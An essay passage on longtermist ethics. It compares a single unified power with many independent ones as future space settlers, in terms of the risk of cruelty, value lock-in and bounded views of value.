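With no rivals, a single power could take its time to reflect and could enforce a ban on cruelty everywhere, which would make s small. But a ruler who ends up controlling everything may be worse than average, and lock-in could make a bad one permanent. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the government, the police and the army with the copies. If regions were independent, a compassionate neighbour could at least offer a cruel one resources to change. This might take few resources if the suffering were a side effect of something else, but a great many if it were the purpose.

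The comparison changes if a small amount of suffering can ruin an otherwise excellent universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill examine views that limit how much good things can add, similarly limit how much bad things can subtract, and then combine the two. If one happy star system gets halfway to the upper limit, one miserable star system subtracts just as much. A civilization that made all the other stars in its reach happy would still get at most half of the possible value. Someone who held such a view and counted every region within reach would much prefer a single power, because it has a 95% chance of avoiding cruelty entirely, while there is almost no chance that a hundred independent powers would all avoid it.

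Some people with suffering-focused or environmentalist views would prefer that nobody settled space and that most of it remained a nature preserve. But if others would settle any galaxies left empty, a civilization could preserve them only by reaching them first and defending them, so it would need to expand nearly as fast as its most aggressive neighbours.
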